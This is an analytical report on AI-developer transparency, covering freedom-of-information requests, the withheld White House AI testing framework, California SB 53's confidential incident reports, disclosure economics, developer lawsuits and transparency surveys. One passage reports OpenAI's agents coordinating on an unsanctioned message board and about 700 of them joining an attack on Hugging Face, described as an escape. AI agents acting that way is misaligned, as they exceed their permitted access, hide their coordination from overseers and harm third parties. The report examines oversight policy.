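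The 443 complaints show that public bodies ignore requests even under a generous law, but not how often, because nobody counts how many requests Norwegians make. The press association thinks many more requests are ignored, since most people who hear nothing never complain to a governor. But some people complained several times, and some municipalities said they had already answered. The complaints also concern local matters such as schools and building plans, not a ministry's dealings with an AI developer. One person told the association that municipalities can break the law freely because governors have no power to punish them. The governor's office for the Oslo region had itself left nearly 1,000 FOI requests unanswered, and its head resigned in December 2024.

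The association also noticed that requests made outside the public journals seemed to go unanswered disproportionately often. These requests were usually sent by email and often asked for "all the documents" in a case. Ordering a specific document from the journal seems more likely to get an answer.

American delays are longer. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that people filed a record 1.7 million federal requests in fiscal year 2025 and that the backlog also reached a record. A simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, against a legal deadline of 20 working days. Marshall, who has litigated requests for journalists for over a decade, says many reporters no longer use the law for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. AI developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so an answer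 that takes half a year may describe a model the developer has already replaced.

### The White House's testing framework

The best-documented recent request about the oversight of AI developers came from Protect Democracy, which asked on August 7, 2026 for the rules under which the US government reviews new models. An executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before anyone else. The order also allowed for "trusted partners" that would get the model early. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only companies in the process would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

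Protect Democracy also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and the government share information on software vulnerabilities. It wanted to know who participates in each of the two programmes and what the legal authority for each is.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) records how the agencies responded. ONCD wrote on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP said the same day that the group had to deliver the request by other means, which restarted the response period on August 25. BIS and the Treasury did not answer the request for expedited processing within ten days. The group sued all four agencies on September 1, before any of them had produced a record.

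OSTP responded quickly to the lawsuit, releasing 132 pages by September 15, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the substance redacted. He learned little more than that two named officials had taken part in the discussions. The same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items, including the text of the framework and the documents naming the trusted partners.

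The government refused to release those as well. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The fullest account of the government's letter, dated October 30, is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site. It describes 30 records, 60 pages in all, every one of them withheld in full:

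- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- A draft executive order from May on the security of AI, also seven pages long, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority. It cited Exemption 5.
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, and said the names came from confidential customer lists.

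A list drawn from a developer's customers is plausibly confidential commercial information, but withholding the framework is harder to defend. Exemption 1 applies only to classified material, and an official had said in August that the framework was not classified. The government can classify a document after receiving a request for it, but only with a senior official's involvement, so the date of classification matters. Exemption 5 protects advice and drafts, but this framework was finished and the White House had gone over it with companies. The exemption also covers the president's communications, including final ones, but in 2013 a federal court in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive that the White House had circulated widely as policy. The government also cited Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute keeps secret, and relied on the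 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act protects cyber-threat information that companies share with the government, and it is not obvious why it would cover rules that the government wrote. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of this as of early November.

After twelve weeks and a lawsuit, the public knew the framework's title, date and length, and knew that officials had written to developers about trusted partners until at least mid-September. All of this came from the index of withheld records, which is a good reason to request one. The index listed no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and it did not show which companies take part in the framework or what the government tests.

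Other recent requests have concerned officials' own use of AI, not developers' safety practices. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist obtained the British technology secretary's ChatGPT conversations under the UK act. In the United States, the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) announces a lawsuit on behalf of The War Horse News, a nonprofit newsroom that wanted to know how senior military officials use generative AI.

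### When a duty to report closes the record

In the White House case, the government had to argue for each exemption. State officials do not have to do this for the most sensitive safety reports, because state lawmakers made those reports confidential in the same laws that require them.

SB 53 added section 22757.13(f) to California's Business and Professions Code, which exempts three kinds of record from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports by employees who work on such risks. The exemption has no time limit and doesn't require a showing that disclosure would cause harm, so the state's Office of Emergency Services can withhold a ten-year-old report about a flaw that the developer fixed in a day.

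Members of the public can also file incident reports with the same office, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The exemption appears to cover those reports too, although the person who filed one can still publish it.

Officials may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Even legislators may not get the full text, because officials may redact what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Federal FOI law would govern a copy sent to the federal government. A state statute does not count under Exemption 3, so the federal agency would need another ground for withholding the copy, most likely Exemption 4. California may also let developers satisfy the incident rules by complying with an equivalent federal law. The only report might then be a federal record from the start.

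The exemption covers the reports but not all related records. A requester can ask the Office of Emergency Services for its instructions to developers or a log of how many reports have arrived, and the attorney general's office for any letters to developers about doubtful redactions. California agencies have 10 days to decide on a request, plus up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. The state has no general administrative appeal, so a requester who is refused can sue in state court, and can recover legal fees if they win. The agency could still withhold these records under a general clause that applies when the public interest clearly favours secrecy, but it would have to justify doing so, which it never has to do for an incident report.

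New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use from the state's freedom of information law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The exemption covers only those two, so a developer's other filings should fall under the ordinary rules unless another provision protects them. Illinois amended its Freedom of Information Act to exempt "specified information" related to SB 315, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page. A requester can find the exact list in the amended act.

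The EU's AI Act protects certain kinds of information, whereas SB 53 exempts whole documents. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidentiality of what they obtain under the act, in particular trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. Articles 53 and 55 apply this rule to the documents that providers of general-purpose models hand over. If a page of a developer's report to the AI Office contains no trade secret or security risk, a requester can argue that the Commission must release that page under the ordinary access rules.

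### Is the secrecy justified?

California's constitution requires lawmakers to give a reason when they limit access to public records. In SB 53, the Legislature reasoned that publishing these reports could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". This concern is serious because a good incident report explains how a model got past its controls, and other people could use that explanation before the developer has fixed the weakness.

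Supporters of secrecy also expect it to make developers more candid. SB 53 requires only a short and plain statement of what happened, so the state depends on developers to say more than the minimum. Supporters argue that a company that expects its report to be published in a newspaper or quoted in court will have lawyers remove whatever the law does not require. KPMG's study of Norway's Transparency Act recorded a similar worry among companies in other industries, which were concerned that their dialogue with the Consumer Authority is open to freedom of information requests. Their concern does not show that they tell the authority less as a result.

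In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 through which pilots and other workers report mistakes and near misses. Many safety specialists credit the confidentiality for the large number of reports. NASA also removes identifying details and publishes many of the individual reports in a searchable database, whereas California will publish only anonymised totals. Removing the developer's identity would be harder in AI, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a description of the model could identify the company.

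The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is also weaker when reporting is compulsory than when it is voluntary, as in NASA's system. A large developer that fails to report an incident in California risks a fine whether or not the public can read the report. Public-records laws already let officials withhold trade secrets and dangerous details, so a state could protect those passages and release the rest.

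The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is some evidence that developers can safely publish a detailed account of an incident. On August 26, 2026, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. According to Protect Democracy, they found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had an unusual incentive to explain itself, because Hugging Face had detected the attack. A developer has much less reason to publish when nobody else noticed the incident, and the exempt report may then be the only written account outside the company.

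Secrecy also hides what the government does with the information. If a state receives ten alarming reports and ignores them, the public can't find out through the public-records law. In September 2026, a coalition made a similar argument when it asked for the release of the White House framework. Semafor counted more than two dozen organisations in the coalition, from the left and right. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government, and argued that open discussion would help it achieve its own aims for AI. Protect Democracy adds that researchers working to prevent another escape like the one in July cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it.

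The case for keeping an incident report secret is strongest in the first weeks after the incident, while other people could still exploit the flaw. It is much weaker for an old report about a flaw the developer has fixed, but SB 53 permanently protects both.

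## Recognising how developers adapt to each duty

Whether developers must publish information or answer questions, they still write the text themselves. A developer with bad news can therefore comply with the law and reveal very little. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and investors in mind, and their models help explain which questions are hard to evade.

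### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove what they know will reveal it, even if no law makes them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman who shows a chart of one furnace's lifetime cost, which makes a sensible customer wonder what he left off it.

Suppose five AI developers ran the same safety test and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where a higher score means a safer model. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which.

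1. If nobody publishes, customers treat every developer as average, with a score of 50. The developers that scored 70 and 90 gain by publishing.
2. Customers now know that the three silent developers scored 10, 30 and 50, an average of 30. The developer with 50 gains by publishing.
3. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and customers can work out its score.

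Economists call this process unraveling. It would make disclosure laws unnecessary if it worked reliably, but *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists some of the conditions under which it can fail: publishing may be costly, or readers may be too naive to hold silence against a company. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) adds a case where the facts keep changing. If proving a result costs anything, companies with recent results pay to prove them and companies with old results keep quiet. An AI developer that last tested a model two versions ago would therefore keep quiet.

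The best companies can also stay silent. Bond and Zeng (2018) describe a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while good restaurants displayed theirs to stand out from worse ones. A famous developer may likewise stay silent because it feels that it has nothing to prove.

### When outsiders cannot tell what the developer knows

The most important exception for AI safety comes from the economist Ronald Dye. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that in 1985 Dye considered a sender who may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. A sender with bad evidence can then pretend to have none.

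In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, each with one model, half never ran a certain test. Of the 50 that did, 25 found their model safe and 25 found it dangerous. The example assumes that the untested models would split the same way. The 25 developers with good results publish them, and the other 75 stay silent.

Readers can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding something. Of the 75 silent developers, 25 have bad results and 50 have none, so the chance that a given one is hiding a bad result is one in three. The chance that its model is dangerous is two in three, because half of the untested models are dangerous too. For a developer with a bad result, that suspicion hurts its reputation less than publishing a result that makes the danger certain, so the 25 stay silent and unraveling stops.

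Now suppose someone with a right to an answer asks each developer, "Did you run this test, and what was the result?" Developers that didn't run the test can truthfully say so. Those with bad results can't say this without lying, so to hide the result they have to refuse to answer, which suggests that it was bad. Some developers that didn't run the test might also refuse, perhaps because they refuse all such questions, and this would make a refusal slightly weaker evidence of a bad result.

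| Situation | Developers that give no result | Hiding a bad result | Chance that a given one is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | 75 stay silent | 25 | 33% |
| Specific question, no lies | 25 refuse | 25 | 100% |
| The same, but 10 untested developers also refuse | 35 refuse | 25 | 71% |
| Specific question, undetected lies | 75 say they ran no test | 25 | 33% |

The last row shows why a right to ask is of little use if nobody checks the answers. If the 25 developers with bad results can safely say that they ran no test, the reader learns nothing by asking. A fine deters lying only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the developer gains from the lie. If hiding a result is worth $10 million to a developer and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the fine has to exceed $200 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. This calculation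 leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and the need for employees to go along with the lie, which may deter developers more than the fine does.

The example also assumes that developers decide whether to test before they think about the question. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies senders who privately choose whether to gather information. A developer that expects the question may skip the test, because an honest "no" leaves readers thinking the chance of danger is 50 percent, while a bad result would make them certain of it. A question about results therefore works best when a law or the developer's safety framework requires the test.

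### Adaptations to publication duties

Several of the best-documented AI cases date from 2025, when safety documents were still voluntary in the United States. They show what developers do when a document is inconvenient, but developers may behave differently when they risk a fine.

The easiest way for developers to adapt is to write vaguely. California's AB 2013, the law on training data, requires a "high-level summary". Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI's summary does much the same, and xAI argues in its lawsuit against the law that even a partial account could show rivals what data to collect. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* concludes that Anthropic's summary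 obviously fails to meet the spirit of the law, although the article's writer doesn't much like the law and has some sympathy with developers on copyright.

When disclosures reveal little, whoever designed the form is partly to blame. *EU AI Act training transparency* notes that under the EU's template for training-data summaries, developers report whether they used a kind of source, but not how much of their data came from it. So a developer that trained overwhelmingly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed data set.

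Developers can also publish late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had waited because the release was "experimental". Under SB 53, developers must now publish the report by the time they release a model, but the law doesn't count it as a release when a developer gives outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer might try to fit a public preview into that exception, but that would be hard to justify if millions of people were using it.

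In Europe, the duty to publish training-data summaries for new models began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that providers refused to publish theirs and suggests that they were delaying, each waiting for another to publish first. It also suggests that developers may be reluctant to admit how similar their data is. Both explanations are guesses, but the first fits well with the year-long gap before enforcement.

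A developer can rewrite its safety framework just before a release. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025 and released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day, after assessing them under the new version. The new version no longer tracked persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and monitoring. The following month, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic listed the change in its policy's public history. Such a change may be a sensible correction, since staff find out which rules don't work just before a release, but by then the developer also knows which rules its model would fail.

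Developers can also avoid publishing a report by classifying a model as one that doesn't need it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said that the model was "not a frontier model". It later explained that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3, and it put some of the test results on a web page. SB 53 improves on this by replacing the developer's judgement with a threshold for computing power, but developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. For updates to a model, the developer's own framework still defines what counts as a substantial change.

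A developer can avoid the public report by keeping a model internal. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. The public knew that the model existed but had no model card for it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held the model back to avoid writing a card, as no law then required one. Developers can still tell the public about an internal model, as OpenAI later did when it volunteered its warning about Astra's hacking ability before that model's release.

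Redaction is the hardest adaptation to document, because outsiders cannot see what a developer removed. There is no clear case of an AI developer misusing redaction, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a passage that anyone could read.

### Adaptations to requests

Few people have a right to question AI developers, so there is less evidence of how developers adapt to a duty to answer. Some of it comes from lawsuits, where a judge can press for an answer, but companies in copyright and antitrust cases have different reasons for caution than they would if asked about safety.

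The simplest way to respond to a request for information is to ignore it. Lager 157 ignored two requests in Norway, but there is no comparable record of an AI developer ignoring a request that it was legally required to answer.

A company may also withdraw its offer to provide information on request. For years OpenAI told the US tax authorities that members of the public could ask to see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. The magazine Wired reported in January 2024 that when it asked for them, OpenAI supplied only a limited financial statement. Wired found out about the change only through this request, when OpenAI said that its policy had changed in 2022, in line with industry standards, and that it no longer distributed other internal documents.

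Some companies answer a different question from the one they were asked, as Norwegian campaigners have complained. The nearest AI example comes from a copyright case that music publishers brought against Anthropic. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in October 2026 the judge called the company's arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. She was speaking to lawyers during argument, and her remarks were not a finding that Anthropic had withheld anything.

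Other developers read the question narrowly. In another copyright case, the plaintiffs asked which magazines Meta had used for training, and Meta named nine issues from a 17-year period. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge said the likelihood of this being the full list "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge did not rule that the answer was false, and Meta may have searched in a way that found only nine. OpenAI's search of its training data for a single email address raised the same difficulty. Still, "nine issues" is a more useful answer than "a range of periodicals" because somebody can test it.

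A company can also reply with a link to something it has already published. This is legitimate if the page contains the answer, and Norway's act allows it. None of the disputes described here involves an AI developer using such a link to avoid a formal request.

Finally, staff may avoid creating a record. A US federal judge who ruled against Google in April 2025, in an antitrust case about advertising, criticised the company for failing to preserve employees' chat messages and for misusing the confidentiality of legal advice. Google has said that it takes its duty to preserve documents seriously. The case was not about AI safety, but it concerns how a frontier developer handles records. If nobody wrote a document, a right to see documents is useless, but a right to ask questions can still help because somebody at the company has to say who approved a release and on what evidence.

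### xAI's lawsuit against California

A developer can also try to get a duty struck down in court. On December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to stop California from enforcing it. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) describes the lawsuit as the first challenge to a transparency law for the AI industry. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who work for a legal nonprofit that supports California in the case, warn that a win for xAI on free speech grounds would show developers how to challenge SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts.

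xAI's first argument is about property. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company says that a model is only as good as its data, that it spends heavily to find sources its rivals lack, and that publishing details of its data sets would destroy valuable trade secrets without compensation. It adds that consumers care how a model performs, so only competitors would benefit.

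US law treats trade secrets as property for this purpose. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the outcome depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 applies even to models released before the law existed, which helps xAI. But xAI must also show that the law would make it reveal an actual secret, and Judge Jesus Bernal was not convinced. On March 4, 2026, he refused to suspend the law and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

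xAI has a problem of its own making here, because it has published a summary. If that broad summary satisfies the law, xAI has given up few secrets. If the law requires much more, the trade-secret argument gets stronger, but then xAI's summary may not comply.

The second argument is that the law forces xAI to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law.

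- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California must show a compelling interest and a rule fitted tightly to it. Few laws survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, California needs a substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary. Bernal applied this test because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gives buyers information about a product.
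- California wants a more relaxed test, for factual statements about products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page sets out a similar position, and argues that the law informs users without placing an undue burden on xAI.

Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from certain medical data. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) also quotes Bernal as writing that xAI had "a distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, of winning on free speech. Bernal wrote that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. A vague summary might therefore help a developer both by revealing little and by serving as evidence that the duty achieves little.

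xAI also calls the law too vague to follow, since it doesn't define "dataset" or say how much detail is enough. Bernal replied that the law lists twelve topics and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As of November 28 the court had not ruled, Popular AI reports, and the law still applied. The appeal decides only whether to suspend the law while the case continues.

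A recent climate ruling from the same court, also preliminary, may be a better guide to safety documents than anything in xAI's case so far. On November 9 the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished factual reports of past emissions from predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject, which the state can compel only if the requirement survives strict scrutiny.

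SB 53 requires developers both to report facts and to make predictions. A developer's report of which tests it ran and their results resembles a report of past emissions. Its assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction about a politically disputed subject. California could argue that a developer's model is a product people buy, so information about its risks is closer to ordinary consumer information than a disclosure of a company's exposure to climate policy is. No court has decided this, but asking a developer whether it ran a test and what the score was looks safer from a free-speech challenge than asking how dangerous it thinks its model is.

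Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes supporters of AB 2013 who think xAI will probably lose. They still worry about the lawsuit, because a broad ruling could affect nearly every disclosure law and repeated requests to suspend such laws could keep information from the public while models improve.

### Do disclosure duties change conduct?

Good evidence on this comes from other industries, and the most encouraging study concerns American mines. A 2010 law made companies listed with the US securities regulator include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law changed only where people would see them. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines, before and after the change. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative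 to the other mines, while workers' productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. The fall in productivity suggests that the companies made real changes and gave up some productivity to do so.

The mining companies had little room for clever wording, because government inspectors issued the citations. Companies have much more freedom in what they write about their supply chains. Since 2012 a California law has required large retailers and manufacturers to say what they do about slavery and human trafficking among their suppliers, even if they do nothing. Birkey and colleagues (2018) read the responses of 105 retailers and judged them more symbolic than substantive. Guoman She (2022) looked at conduct instead, comparing companies covered by the law with similar ones that were not. She found that covered companies did more to check their suppliers and that the suppliers' human-rights record improved.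 Both findings can be true, since a company may start checking its suppliers because it has to describe its checks, and still write a dull statement about them.

Companies can also improve a reported number without improving what it measures. When New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of individual heart surgeons' patients, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons operated on healthier patients than before, and that sicker patients did worse. Similarly, an AI developer might pick tests that its model will pass.

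Even well-known evidence that disclosure works can turn out to be wrong. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. In 2019 Daniel Ho, one of the researchers behind the "three fallacies" of AI data disclosure, re-examined the case with colleagues. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway. Illness fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

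Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 disclosure policies which found that poor information and loopholes often make such policies ineffective or even counterproductive. Compared with the mining case, AI safety documents have a serious weakness because the developer runs most of the tests, chooses what to summarise and writes the summary, and no inspector issues citations. Disclosure policies probably have more effect where they require facts that somebody else can check.

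### Signs of a full or an evasive answer

The following signs can appear in published documents as well as in replies to requests. Each can have an innocent explanation, such as an employee who doesn't know the answer, so one sign is a reason to write back, and several together are a reason to complain.

- A full answer deals with the question in the request. If someone asks whether the developer tested the final version of a model, "we test our models extensively" is evasive.
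- It says whether the developer ran the test, even if it withholds the result. "We did not run it", "we ran it but won't publish the score" and "we don't know" mean very different things, and an evasive answer blurs them.
- It names the version of the model and gives the date of the test. An undated result may belong to an older model.
- It says what the developer did or will do. Words such as "may", "where appropriate" and "industry-leading" commit the company to nothing.
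- If the answer depends on a label such as "experimental", "not frontier" or "not substantially modified", it gives the definition and the facts that put the model on that side of the line. It is a bad sign if the definition first appears in the answer.
- It explains where the company looked. "We found no incidents" means little without the period, the records searched and what the company counts as an incident.
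- It gives a reason for each omission and supplies the rest. A general reference to security or trade secrets that covers the whole reply is evasive.
- A link leads to a passage that answers the question. It is worth checking an archive to see whether the company changed that page after the request arrived.
- It contains some bad news. A developer that has tested a powerful model thoroughly will normally have found something wrong, and Norway's Consumer Authority takes a similar view of companies that report no harm.
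- Somebody outside the team that wrote it, such as an auditor, a contractor or a former employee, could show that it was false.

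## Comparing what asking and publishing reveal

Counting the facts that asking and publishing have each produced would not show which reveals more, because people usually ask for what they could not find in published documents, and those questions are harder to answer.

A fair comparison would seek the same facts from the same developer, both in what it publishes and by asking. Researchers would list the facts they wanted before reading any documents, so that the list did not favour what developers like to publish. One item might be whether the developer changed a model after its last safety tests. Researchers would look for each fact in everything the developer had published before asking for it, because a developer that has received a question may then publish the answer. They would record whether each method produced a specific answer, and someone would need to check whether a sample of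 the answers was true. To separate the effect of a legal right to information from the effect of simply asking, the developer would have to be legally required to answer half of the questions.

No study appears to have compared what asking and publishing reveal about AI safety. Such a comparison can't be completed for now because the public has no legal right to question AI developers about safety. The nearest evidence comes from two projects that ask developers to answer voluntarily and from experiments on public bodies. In Norway, campaigners say that companies often tell them more than they publish, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

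### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, and a change in its method allows a partial comparison between asking and publishing. In 2023 the team searched for public information on ten developers. In 2024 it kept the same indicators but asked developers to report on each one. It contacted 19 developers and received 14 reports (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024).

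| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | The team's own search | Developers' reports | Reports from 7, the team's search for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 altered, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 21-point rise from 2023 to 2024 overstates the effect of asking. Six of the 2024 developers were new to the Index, two from 2023 declined to take part, and five of the eight that returned chose a different model. Developers may also have published more in the meantime without being asked.

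The 2024 edition alone provides a better measure, because the team recorded which information had not been public before the process began. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, or 233 pieces of information in all. This raised the average score by 14.2 points, so the same developers, assessed on the same models and indicators, would have averaged about 44 on what they had already published.

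However, developers varied widely around the average. New information accounted for about half the points of three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. OpenAI disclosed only one new fact, that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and OpenAI's score rose by one point.

Much of the new information was also easy to give. The largest share was about the people who label data, mainly because several developers said they used no outside workers for this. Twelve of the 14 developers described their models' dangers, but only five scored for evaluating unintentional harm and four for evaluating intentional harm. Asking therefore revealed a good deal about how smaller companies build their models, but much less about tests for danger.

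Some developers told the team they withheld information because they feared lawsuits over their training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others did not have the information, or needed to get it from a cloud provider or a customer. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing anything. A legal deadline might speed up that process, but a right to existing information would not cover figures that nobody has calculated. Some developers also said they told their customers more than they could tell the public, which is a reason to ask a bank or insurer that uses the model.

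The 2025 edition is harder to interpret. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, but only seven sent reports, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The lower average score may not be due only to the missing reports, because the team also replaced most of the indicators and made some of them stricter. Meta and OpenAI lost 29 and 14 points even though they sent reports, while Anthropic sent none and lost five.

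Later in the same edition, the team sent all 13 companies their draft scores and asked them to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. A few of the changes came from the team making its scoring more consistent.

Wan and colleagues also found that published facts are easy to miss. For the six companies that sent no report, an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources as the human team. On average, it found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the team had found on eight indicators. Some facts that researchers count as newly disclosed may therefore have already been public.

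### The AI Safety Index survey

Few of the Transparency Index's indicators concern severe risks. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to the six questions about safety practice. On April 20, 2026, the institute sent nine companies 34 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal deployment and other safety practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five of eight companies had answered for the previous edition, Fortune (2025) reported.

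The five companies that answered in 2026 hold the top five places in the Index, and the four that did not answer hold the bottom four. The theory of disclosure would predict this ranking if companies with worse practices stay silent, but the result is partly circular. The reviewers who set the grades read the answers, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

One survey answer allows something close to the fair comparison described above. The survey asked each company whether the released version of its latest flagship model was the one that went through the final round of safety tests. Google DeepMind replied that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and that the model card did not mention them. Asking therefore revealed changes that a reader of the card could not have learned about. If the changes were as small as Google DeepMind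 says, they probably mattered little for safety, but outsiders cannot check. The institute also printed the same answer under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's own answer is unknown.

OpenAI gave direct answers to several other questions:

- Outside testers finished their safety tests after OpenAI had already made the model broadly available to its own staff.
- OpenAI had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk.
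- It did not train GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to see how capable the model could become. OpenAI considers this test unnecessary for a model whose weights it does not release, and tested a version without the usual refusals instead.
- It was still implementing its published safety framework.

The last answer might interest California's attorney general, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but it does not prove a breach, because a framework can include safeguards that no current model needs. Anthropic and Meta said they had "substantially implemented" their frameworks. Companies that chose this survey option were asked to name the parts they had not yet implemented, but neither company did so.

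Multiple-choice questions seem to have produced clearer answers than questions that left room for an explanation. In the survey, OpenAI chose "Other" for the level of safety testing it requires before broad internal deployment. It then described its plans and how it monitors coding agents inside the company, but did not state what testing it requires. For the next question, on which safeguards it requires for internal use, OpenAI referred back to the same passage.

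The institute did not verify the answers, and companies could skip questions and knew the institute would publish everything they wrote. Even so, the survey produced specific statements on subjects that safety documents often cover poorly. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, similarly called the companies' answers to the previous edition "critical new information", although Cumming was writing for the institute that ran the survey.

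Both indexes show what happens when a well-known organisation asks companies questions and then publishes a score. An ordinary person who sends the same questions has less influence and would probably receive fewer answers. A legal right to request information would oblige companies such as xAI to answer that person or give a reason for refusing. But it might also make the answers more guarded, because a company may speak more freely to an institute that cannot sue it than to a stranger who could take the reply to a regulator.

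### Experiments with legal and informal requests

In *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni (2017) measured the effect of a legal right to information on public bodies. In June 2015, they emailed 4,312 parish and town councils, the lowest level of local government in England, to ask for each council's organisation chart, meaning a list of councillors and their responsibilities. They randomly chose which councils received a formal FOI request and which received an informal one. The informal email said that it was not an FOI request, because English law can treat any written request for information as one.

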